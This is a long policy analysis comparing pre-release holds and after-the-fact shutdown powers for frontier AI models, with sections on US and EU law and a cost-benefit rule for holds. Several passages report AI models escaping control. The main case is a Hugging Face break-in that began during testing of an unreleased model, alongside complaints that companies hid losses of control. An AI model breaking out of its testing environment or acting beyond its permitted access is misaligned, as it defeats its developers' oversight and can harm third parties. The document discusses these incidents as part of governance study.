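President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the shutdown. The official text is the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It tells agencies to design a voluntary framework with three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber skills.
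2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The government and the developer together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defenses.

An earlier draft, from May, would have allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group.

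Under the order's wording, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer than news reports suggest when they describe the 30 days as the time before public release. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the restricted rollout as lasting two weeks. Axios reported that OpenAI called such reviews unsustainable.

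Whether a model is covered depends only on its cyber skills, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would apparently not qualify.

The order does not require developers to take part. Section 3(c) rules out using it to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under it if the government took 60 days instead of 30. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks.

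But developers that refuse could face consequences. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" against developers that don't do so voluntarily, and that the industry now knows this. CFIUS relies on the same kind of pressure, since most buyers aren't required to file but risk a forced sale later if they don't.

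CFIUS also rewards honest filers with safe harbor if it clears their deals. The executive order offers developers nothing similar. Anthropic says it worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and the export order came anyway. Other developers could reasonably conclude that giving the government early access won't protect them, although withholding it would probably look worse.

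### A framework nobody has published

The agencies finished the framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and the White House discussed it with companies the next day. The White House had still not published the text on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or on 13 October, according to Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

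De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable and that some technical details should stay secret. She objects to the procedure, because outsiders can't tell what starts the 30 days, what would justify an extension or what happens when the time runs out. She wants developers to be free to release a model once the time runs out, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. She points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

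Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, wants the framework to stay flexible. He said a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the process. Models change quickly, so this is a fair objection to fixed technical thresholds, but it is a poor reason to keep deadlines and appeal routes secret, since a new model doesn't make those out of date.

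### Are open-weight models exempt?

Open-weight models are probably exempt from US testing, but no official text confirms this. The executive order doesn't mention open weights. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that the White House told American companies on 4 August that Chinese open-weight models would not be subject to testing. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported the same of open-weight models made by US companies. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also describes an exemption. In October, Conner still listed which models the framework covers as an unresolved question.

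If the reports are right, the exemption covers the models that most need a check before release, since nobody can recall published weights. Little is lost by exempting Chinese models, because their developers had little reason to volunteer for an American review and the government can download and test the weights after release, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. For an American open-weight model, the government would give up its best chance to find a problem while the developer could still withhold the weights.

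The administration has reasons for this choice. Cairncross said it wants to support American open-source AI, and leading technology executives argue that open models improve security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. Those reviews would apply to his own company, but they would also burden the cheaper open models that compete with it.

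### What changed between October and December 2026?

Washington produced a new task force and several proposals, but no new law on AI releases. Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September, promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)). On 4 October the President set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has 120 days to report, until about 1 February 2027.

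The Super Intelligence Force's charter includes standards for advanced models and whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton said on 17 October that the government should be "the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*). A reporting duty would help the government learn of dangers sooner, but it would not by itself let anyone stop a release.

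Several bills would require evaluations before deployment or create ways to suspend dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November (Tam, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*). A business leaders' group wants the government to have the power to halt models that pose a catastrophic risk (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January.

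Anthropic has written its own bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes as an early, private draft. Under it, only the Commerce Department could block a model, and only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

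Under those rules, Lutnick could not have shut off Fable 5 by letter, and the evidence that became public in June would almost certainly have been too weak to persuade a judge. That makes the draft attractive to Anthropic. It would also give a developer a court hearing, which CFIUS gives a foreign buyer only after the President has decided. But if a model really were helping an attacker, the government would have to take time to prepare a case while the attack went on.

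### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission the kind of explicit authority that the Commerce Department lacked. It applies to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026.

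The Act calls this a request, but a provider that ignores it can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making the request, the Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. It may also open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

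Article 93 lets the Commission act where "necessary and appropriate", a loose test. Only the clause on reducing risk expressly requires that an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The provider has better procedural protection than Anthropic had. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the provider at least ten working days to reply, though it can skip this step in an emergency. The EU's Court of Justice can review any fine.

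Under the EU's AI Act, providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the test for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A provider may therefore have to notify the Commission before release, but it doesn't have to wait for approval.

Article 93 has no exemption for open-weight models, though a recall would not reach copies people had already downloaded. It is unconfirmed whether the Commission has used Article 93 against any model.

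### The three powers compared

| | US export-control letter | Executive Order 14409 | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Risk of military-intelligence use, or an emerging technology essential to national security | A developer volunteers a model, and its cyber skills meet a classified threshold | The Commission finds action "necessary and appropriate" |
| **Timing** | No fixed point; three days after release in June 2026, with immediate effect | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No fixed deadline; usually after a request for information or an evaluation |
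| **Legal force** | Binding, but authority over hosted access is doubtful | Voluntary, with export controls as a threat | A request, backed by fines of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |
| **Reasons owed** | No published standard; Anthropic says it got no details | None in the order; framework unpublished | Exact grounds, and normally a chance to reply |
| **Appeal** | No published route for a shutdown; a customer sued | None in the order | Court of Justice can review fines |
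| **Reach over open weights** | Strongest before publication, doubtful afterwards | Reportedly exempt | Covered, but existing copies remain |

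## Could after-the-fact review replace a hold before release?

After-the-fact review could probably replace a hold for most hosted models, provided the government had a fast and lawful way to order a shutdown. It could not replace a hold for an open-weight model with a dangerous ability, because nobody can withdraw the model by the time a review starts. But holds have drawbacks too, and they are worthwhile only if officials have a fair chance of finding the danger in time.

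### The argument for waiting until something goes wrong

CFIUS lets most deals close unexamined, which spares harmless buyers a delay, and keeps a power to undo the few bad ones. Someone who wanted to treat AI releases the same way would have to believe four things:

1. Somebody will notice when a released model is dangerous.
2. The government will act quickly once it knows.
3. Withdrawing the model will stop the harm.
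4. The threat of withdrawal will make developers bring risky models to the government before release.

Early submission would help most, since the government would see risky models in time without making everyone wait. But developers will submit early only if they expect the government to notice a danger, act on it and take away something they value.

### Would anyone notice?

CFIUS has to pick risky deals out of thousands each year, and some never appear in any database. AI releases are easier to find because developers usually announce their models, but it is much harder to find out whether a model is dangerous. Brundage (2026) and his co-authors conclude that outsiders "lack reliable ways" to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

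The provider of a hosted model has the best evidence, because it can see what users ask for and what the model does. It also has a financial reason to interpret that evidence in its own favor. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the company and public testers disagree about a model. In September, a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) complained to Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

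A legal duty to report incidents would help. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Anthropic's draft bill would require outside evaluators to report an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts.

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The break-in began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have required a report on it.

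Anyone can test a model with open weights, so outside researchers may find a dangerous ability sooner than they would on a service that blocks their requests. But nobody can watch what people do with private copies, so a government may hear of misuse only from a victim, who probably can't tell which model the attacker used.

### Would the government act in time?

The government can move fast against a hosted model. It restricted Fable 5 three days after release, whereas recent presidential orders against completed deals took about 18 months or more. But that June order was fast partly because it rested on doubtful authority and came with little explanation. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, notes that a customer's lawsuit invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of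 great economic or political importance. If a court accepted that argument against a future order, the model could become available again while the danger remained.

Congress could authorize the government to suspend a released model, but the conditions it attached could delay action. The Atlantic Council wants the executive branch to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before it suspends a widely used model. Two committees in each chamber of Congress would get the finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. These conditions would protect developers well, but requiring that finding would force the government to wait until the harm was broad and already happening, which gives up much of the advantage of a quick shutdown.

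The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, comes closer to what after-the-fact review would need to replace a hold before release. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Secretary could act before anyone was hurt. A slower danger, such as a model that steadily makes fraud cheaper, would probably not meet the test.

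Acting quickly helps much less with open weights. An order on the day of release might limit how widely the model spreads, but it would do nothing about people who had already downloaded it, and they are likely to include anyone who was waiting for the release.

The third claim, that withdrawal stops the harm, is mostly true of hosted models but false of open-weight ones. The British committee lists the lack of a power to halt deployment and the lack of safeguards for "irreversible release" as separate gaps in the law. Separating them seems right, because a power to halt deployment would do almost nothing about irreversible releases.

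### Would developers come forward?

A developer deciding whether to submit a model faces much the same choice as a buyer deciding whether to file with CFIUS. The developer gains by submitting if F < p × L, where F is now the cost of submission, p is the chance of a later shutdown, and L is the loss from that shutdown.

For a hosted model from a leading company, L is very large, since a shutdown would stop revenue from every customer at once. The chance p is also higher than for most unfiled deals, because the government knows the model exists. So the threat of later action should persuade these companies more easily than it persuades the lens maker.

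The benefit to companies of submitting early is less clear, since early testing of Fable 5 didn't spare Anthropic the export order. If early submission doesn't lower p, a company has little reason to pay F. The Atlantic Council also worries that companies may stop sharing information if their disclosures can trigger enforcement, so it wants review thresholds that don't depend on what companies volunteer.

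For open weights, L may be close to zero. A developer that mainly wants people to use its model gets that on the day of release, much as a buyer who wants design files can copy them in the first week after a deal closes. The government would have to rely on fines, which are hard to collect from a company in another country.

The AI Kill Switch Act sets fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and an operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. On that description, a brand-new model or one whose developer gives it away may fall outside the law.

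### What a hold costs

The obvious drawback of a hold is delay, since thirty days is a large part of a lead that may last only a few months. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require a review before a covered model's first release and again after any substantial modification. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* gives the review period as 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more. A developer that substantially changed its model four times a year could spend 120 to 240 days under review, though it could presumably keep offering the old version.

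Rasser worries that unpredictable interruptions push customers toward Chinese models, which are cheaper and often nearly as good. A fixed and published review period should drive away fewer customers than a sudden shutdown, because customers can plan around a launch that comes a month late.

Critics also object to secrecy. The White House has kept its voluntary review framework from the public, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain it, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). De Mooy adds that about 100 organizations get early access to models under unpublished criteria. She compares this to an industrial policy without accountability, since a small firm or a university has no way to ask for the same access. These are good reasons to publish the rules but weaker reasons to prefer later review, because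 CFIUS is at least as secretive after a deal has closed.

Political misuse is harder to dismiss. In March 2026, after Anthropic had tried to restrict the use of its models, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and a senior official there publicly called its chief executive "a liar". Rasser, who recounts the dispute, thinks an observer could reasonably suspect that personal animosity influenced the June shutdown, although his argument doesn't depend on it. The shutdown order came after release, so later review can be abused too. But with a hold, an official who dislikes a company could block a release by leaving the review unfinished, and never have to defend an order in public.

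Like De Mooy's proposal, the Gottheimer-Lawler bill would permit deployment if the government failed to finish its review by a deadline. This rule is sensible for a hosted model, because the government can still order a shutdown if it later finds a problem, but an open-weight release after a missed deadline could not be undone.

Tests before release also miss abilities that a model gains later, when somebody connects it to new tools or trains it further. Testers look for the dangers they already expect. The June executive order covers only cyber skills, whereas the Gottheimer-Lawler bill would add chemical, biological and radiological weapons. A review before public release also comes too late to prevent accidents in the laboratory, like the Hugging Face break-in.

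Finally, a hold can keep a useful tool from people defending their own systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage if they get the tools before attackers do. If a model could find a serious flaw in hospital software, delaying its release by a month would leave the flaw open that much longer. OpenAI still asks governments to strengthen the institutions that evaluate models before deployment. Early access during a hold recovers part of the benefit for the trusted defenders who receive it.

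### Shavell's four conditions

Economists studied a similar choice long before AI. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell named four considerations for deciding when society should set safety rules in advance and when it should let people act freely and make them pay for any harm.

The first factor is who knows more about the risk. If a company understands its product better than a regulator does, it is better to let the company choose its own precautions and make it pay when they fail. Developers know their models better than officials do, which favors acting after release. But the government knows more about some threats, such as which flaws in military networks a foreign intelligence service is trying to exploit.

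The second is whether the company could pay for the harm. A firm with $50 million would lose all of it in either a $100 million accident or a $10 billion one, so it has no financial reason to care which happens. The largest AI companies could pay for quite serious damage, but a small laboratory that publishes weights could not, and no company could pay for an epidemic.

Shavell also considered that an injurer might never face a lawsuit because the harm was spread over many victims, took years to appear or was difficult to trace. A provider's records may link an attack to a hosted model, but an attack planned on a private copy of an open-weight model leaves much less evidence. This favors setting rules for open-weight models in advance.

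The last is administrative cost. Regulation costs money in every case, while lawsuits cost money only when something goes wrong. This is a strong argument against reviewing thousands of foreign investments each year before they close. It is a weaker argument against reviewing the most advanced AI models before release, because there are so few of them.

Shavell thought it was often best to use both tools. But his analysis fits CFIUS-style review badly in one respect, because the after-the-fact remedy he had in mind was a lawsuit that makes the injurer pay for the harm. A forced sale or shutdown takes the asset away, and the owner's loss may be far more or far less than the damage the asset did. For example, a developer whose model caused $5 billion of damage might lose $100 million in sales. After-the-fact review therefore gives weaker incentives than full liability would, and it still needs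 officials who understand the risk.

### Arrow and Fisher on decisions that can't be reversed

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher consider a planner who must decide whether to develop a wild area. She can't restore the area once it is developed, but if she waits, she can still develop it later. When she expects to learn more in the meantime, waiting has extra value, even if she doesn't mind taking risks.

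Publishing weights has the same structure. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of being safe, in which case publishing it brings $10 million in benefits, and a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, in which case publishing it causes a net loss of $50 million. Publishing today is worth $4 million on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50), so it looks worthwhile. But if a month of testing would reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous, and would reduce the benefits of publishing a safe model from $10 million to $9 million, waiting is worth $8.1 million on average (0.9 × 9), because the developer never publishes a dangerous model.

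Now suppose the model is hosted, and the provider can shut it down after only $2 million of harm. Releasing it at once is worth $8.8 million (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2), which is better than waiting. The ability to reverse the release changes the answer, even though the model and the chance of danger are the same as before.

The argument depends on the planner learning something during the wait. If the government holds a model for 30 days and nobody runs a useful test, the planner learns nothing from the delay. Some things can also be learned only once a model is in use, which is a reason to offer it through a hosted service before publishing its weights.

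Arrow and Fisher's planner also controls the whole valley, but a developer that waits doesn't stop a rival from publishing a similar model next week. Waiting can cause permanent losses too, for instance if attackers rob a company through a flaw that the delayed model would have found.

### When is a hold worth its cost?

A simple rule combines these points. A hold of d days that costs c a day is worth it if

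c × d < s × q × h × t

Here q is the chance that the model is dangerous, s is the chance that the hold reveals the danger, h is the daily harm from a dangerous model, and t is the number of days the harm would otherwise last. The cost c includes both users' losses from waiting and the developer's lost income. The rule assumes that if the review reveals a danger, the developer fixes it or doesn't release the model.

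All of the following values are invented:

- The hold lasts 30 days and costs $2 million a day, or $60 million in total.
- The model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous.
- The review has a 50 percent chance of finding the danger.
- A dangerous model does $20 million of harm a day.

On average, the hold then prevents $500,000 of harm (0.5 × 0.05 × $20 million) for each of the t days the harm would otherwise last. It prevents more harm than it costs if t is more than 120 days.

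| Case | Days of harm (t) | Expected harm prevented | Worth $60 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, shut down after 10 days | 10 | $5 million | No |
| Hosted model, shut down after 18 months | About 550 | About $275 million | Yes |
| Open weights, harm lasts two years | 730 | $365 million | Yes |
| Open weights, but a rival publishes a similar model after two months | 60 | $30 million | No |

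With these numbers, the result depends on t. For the hosted model that the provider shuts down in ten days, even a perfect test would prevent only $10 million of harm on average. With the original 50 percent test, the hold would be worthwhile only if the model had at least a 60 percent chance of being dangerous, and few developers would release a model like that anyway. For open weights that do harm for two years, a chance of just over 0.8 percent is enough.

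The table also shows why speed matters so much to the case for later review. If a government took as long to act on a hosted model as CFIUS and the President have taken to act on completed deals, a reversible release would be almost as bad as an irreversible one.

The best objection to a hold on open weights is that a rival, like the one in the last row, may soon publish a model that does the same harm. The hold would then prevent only the harm done before the rival's release. The objection is weaker if the hold covers the rival too. An American law could cover every American developer but not a Chinese one, so the value of an American hold depends partly on how far American open-weight models are ahead of Chinese ones.

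The answer also depends on what share of dangers the review would find. If it would find only 5 percent, the hold on open weights would prevent about $37 million of harm over two years, which is less than the hold costs. The hold would break even at about 8 percent. If the tests are bad enough, a hold isn't worth its cost even when nobody can reverse the release.

The rule also assumes that harm builds up day by day. It doesn't fit a single attack made possible on the first morning, because even a quick shutdown would come after the damage. For such an attack, the right-hand side becomes s × q × H, where H is the total damage. With the same chances, a 30-day hold is worth $60 million if H is above $2.4 billion, whether the model is hosted or open-weight. Whether hosted models need a hold thus depends on whether the worst harm would be sudden, which nobody can measure yet.

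### Four possible designs

| Design | Hosted models | Open weights | Closest proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review afterwards only | Works if orders are quick and the harm is gradual | Too late | AI Kill Switch Act |
| A hold for every covered model | Delays many harmless releases | Stops the dangers that tests can find | American AI Security Act |
| A hold only for irreversible releases | No wait, but relies on a quick shutdown | Stops the dangers that tests can find | The British committee's call for safeguards |
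| Voluntary submission with safe harbor | Attracts companies with much to lose | Gives little reason to submit | Executive Order 14409, which has no safe harbor |

The calculation above supports a hold only for irreversible releases, combined with a fast shutdown power for everything else. This would delay only the releases where a mistake would last longest. It would also encourage developers to offer a model as a hosted service first, and they would learn a good deal from those months of hosting. But the hold would burden open-weight developers, many of them smaller companies, and protect the hosted services they compete with. Limiting the hold to models above a certain level of cyber or biological ability would reduce this problem, because most open models would never reach that level.

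None of the American bills discussed here takes this approach. De Mooy comes fairly close, since she wants reviewers to consider how a developer plans to release a model, including whether it will publish the weights. The White House has reportedly done the opposite and exempted open-weight models from its voluntary testing.

Most of the proposals for a hold cover both hosted and open models. Under the Gottheimer-Lawler bill, the National Security Agency would test models, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. This is stricter than the merger waiting period, after which the government must persuade a court if it wants to block the deal. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have also discussed a power to block unsafe models.

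Rasser proposes an independent agency that would act both before and after release. It would have 30 days to review a model before release, with outside validation and written findings. For an acute threat, it could conduct an emergency review in 72 hours and issue a temporary order. It would then have to give the developer a written decision within 30 days. Orders would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. The remedy would depend on the problem, so a narrow way around a model's safeguards might require only a patch and monitoring.

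The usual objection is that industry would capture such an agency or the White House would politicize it. Rasser replies that the present system is already open to capture, because the June shutdown followed one company's claims about another's product. He would give the agency's leaders fixed terms and protect its budget. These safeguards should help, but a President determined to punish a company would still have other tools.

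*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, which appeared in November 2026 with no named author and is available on the Washington Sun's website, goes further in rejecting late review. It argues that outside researchers usually get involved only after something has gone wrong, when "it's already too late to prevent the harm". It calls for a public scale of hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models, and check the safeguards during development.

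Embedded examiners could make a long hold unnecessary because they would already know the model by the time it was ready for release. They might also have seen the Hugging Face tests going wrong. But the document doesn't say whether an examiner could stop a release, and an examiner who could only object could not replace a hold.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also proposed embedded evaluators. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that in a post on 30 November he called for independent testing, with government authority to block unsafe models, and for a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. That wait would come before an internal use, so it addresses a danger that a hold before public release would miss.

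Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would go beyond reviewing models. AI companies would need a federal charter to operate and approval before releasing high-risk systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

The bills at the other end rely mainly on information and emergency orders. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the FRONTIER Act, calls the act "a visibility bill at heart" and describes its main parts as transparency reports, independent audits and incident reporting, backed by a strong emergency power.

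Hardly any of these proposals mention CFIUS. The Atlantic Council comes closest when it suggests borrowing the written findings and congressional notifications of "sanctions and foreign investment law", but it leaves out the power to undo a completed deal. A White House adviser instead compared a possible security review to the approval of new drugs, Jayapal used the oversight of national banks as a model, and the unsigned November framework draws on nuclear safety and the handling of dangerous pathogens. In all of these fields the government does much of its checking in advance, so people who want early review have little reason to mention CFIUS.

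### Would safe harbor work for a model?

A safe harbor like CFIUS's could give developers a reason to submit models voluntarily. It would have to be narrower than CFIUS's, because a model's known abilities can change greatly after clearance.

They can change because the developer trains the model further, as Z.ai did when it turned GLM-5.2 into the much more capable GLM-5.3. They can also change because a customer gives the model new tools or somebody finds a better way to prompt it. In the last case, the model is still the one the government approved, and only people's understanding of it has improved.

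CFIUS accepts a similar risk when it clears a deal like the sale of the Ohio camera firm. That may be reasonable for a company whose circumstances change slowly, but it would be a mistake for a hosted model whose cyber skills turned out, two months after clearance, to be far greater than the testers had thought. The government would have given up its power to order a shutdown, even though a shutdown would work because the model is hosted.

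Under a better arrangement, the government couldn't fine or otherwise punish a company for a danger that nobody had found, as long as the company had submitted its model honestly and followed the agreed conditions. The government could still order the company to limit or withdraw the model. The company would have less certainty than a cleared foreign buyer, but more than Anthropic had in June, when the Commerce Department reportedly threatened it with criminal charges.

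The clearance could apply to one version of the model and one form of release, so that approval for a hosted service wouldn't cover publishing the weights. It could also expire. According to Blockport, OpenAI has committed under European rules to consider at least every six months whether its safety reports on its most capable models need updating, and it must revise them if further training changes a model's abilities or new integrations increase the risk. A government could reopen a clearance after the same events, but it would need to define them narrowly. If any small update or new test result could reopen one, developers would get little assurance from a clearance and would have no more reason to come forward than they have now.

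For open weights, a promise not to order a withdrawal has almost no value, because such an order would achieve little. Protection from fines or lawsuits would be worth more to the developer, but it would also remove one of the few remaining reasons to be careful about what others might later do with the weights. If the government offered that protection at all, it would make sense to require testers to retrain the model first, as a capable outside group would, and see what it could then do.
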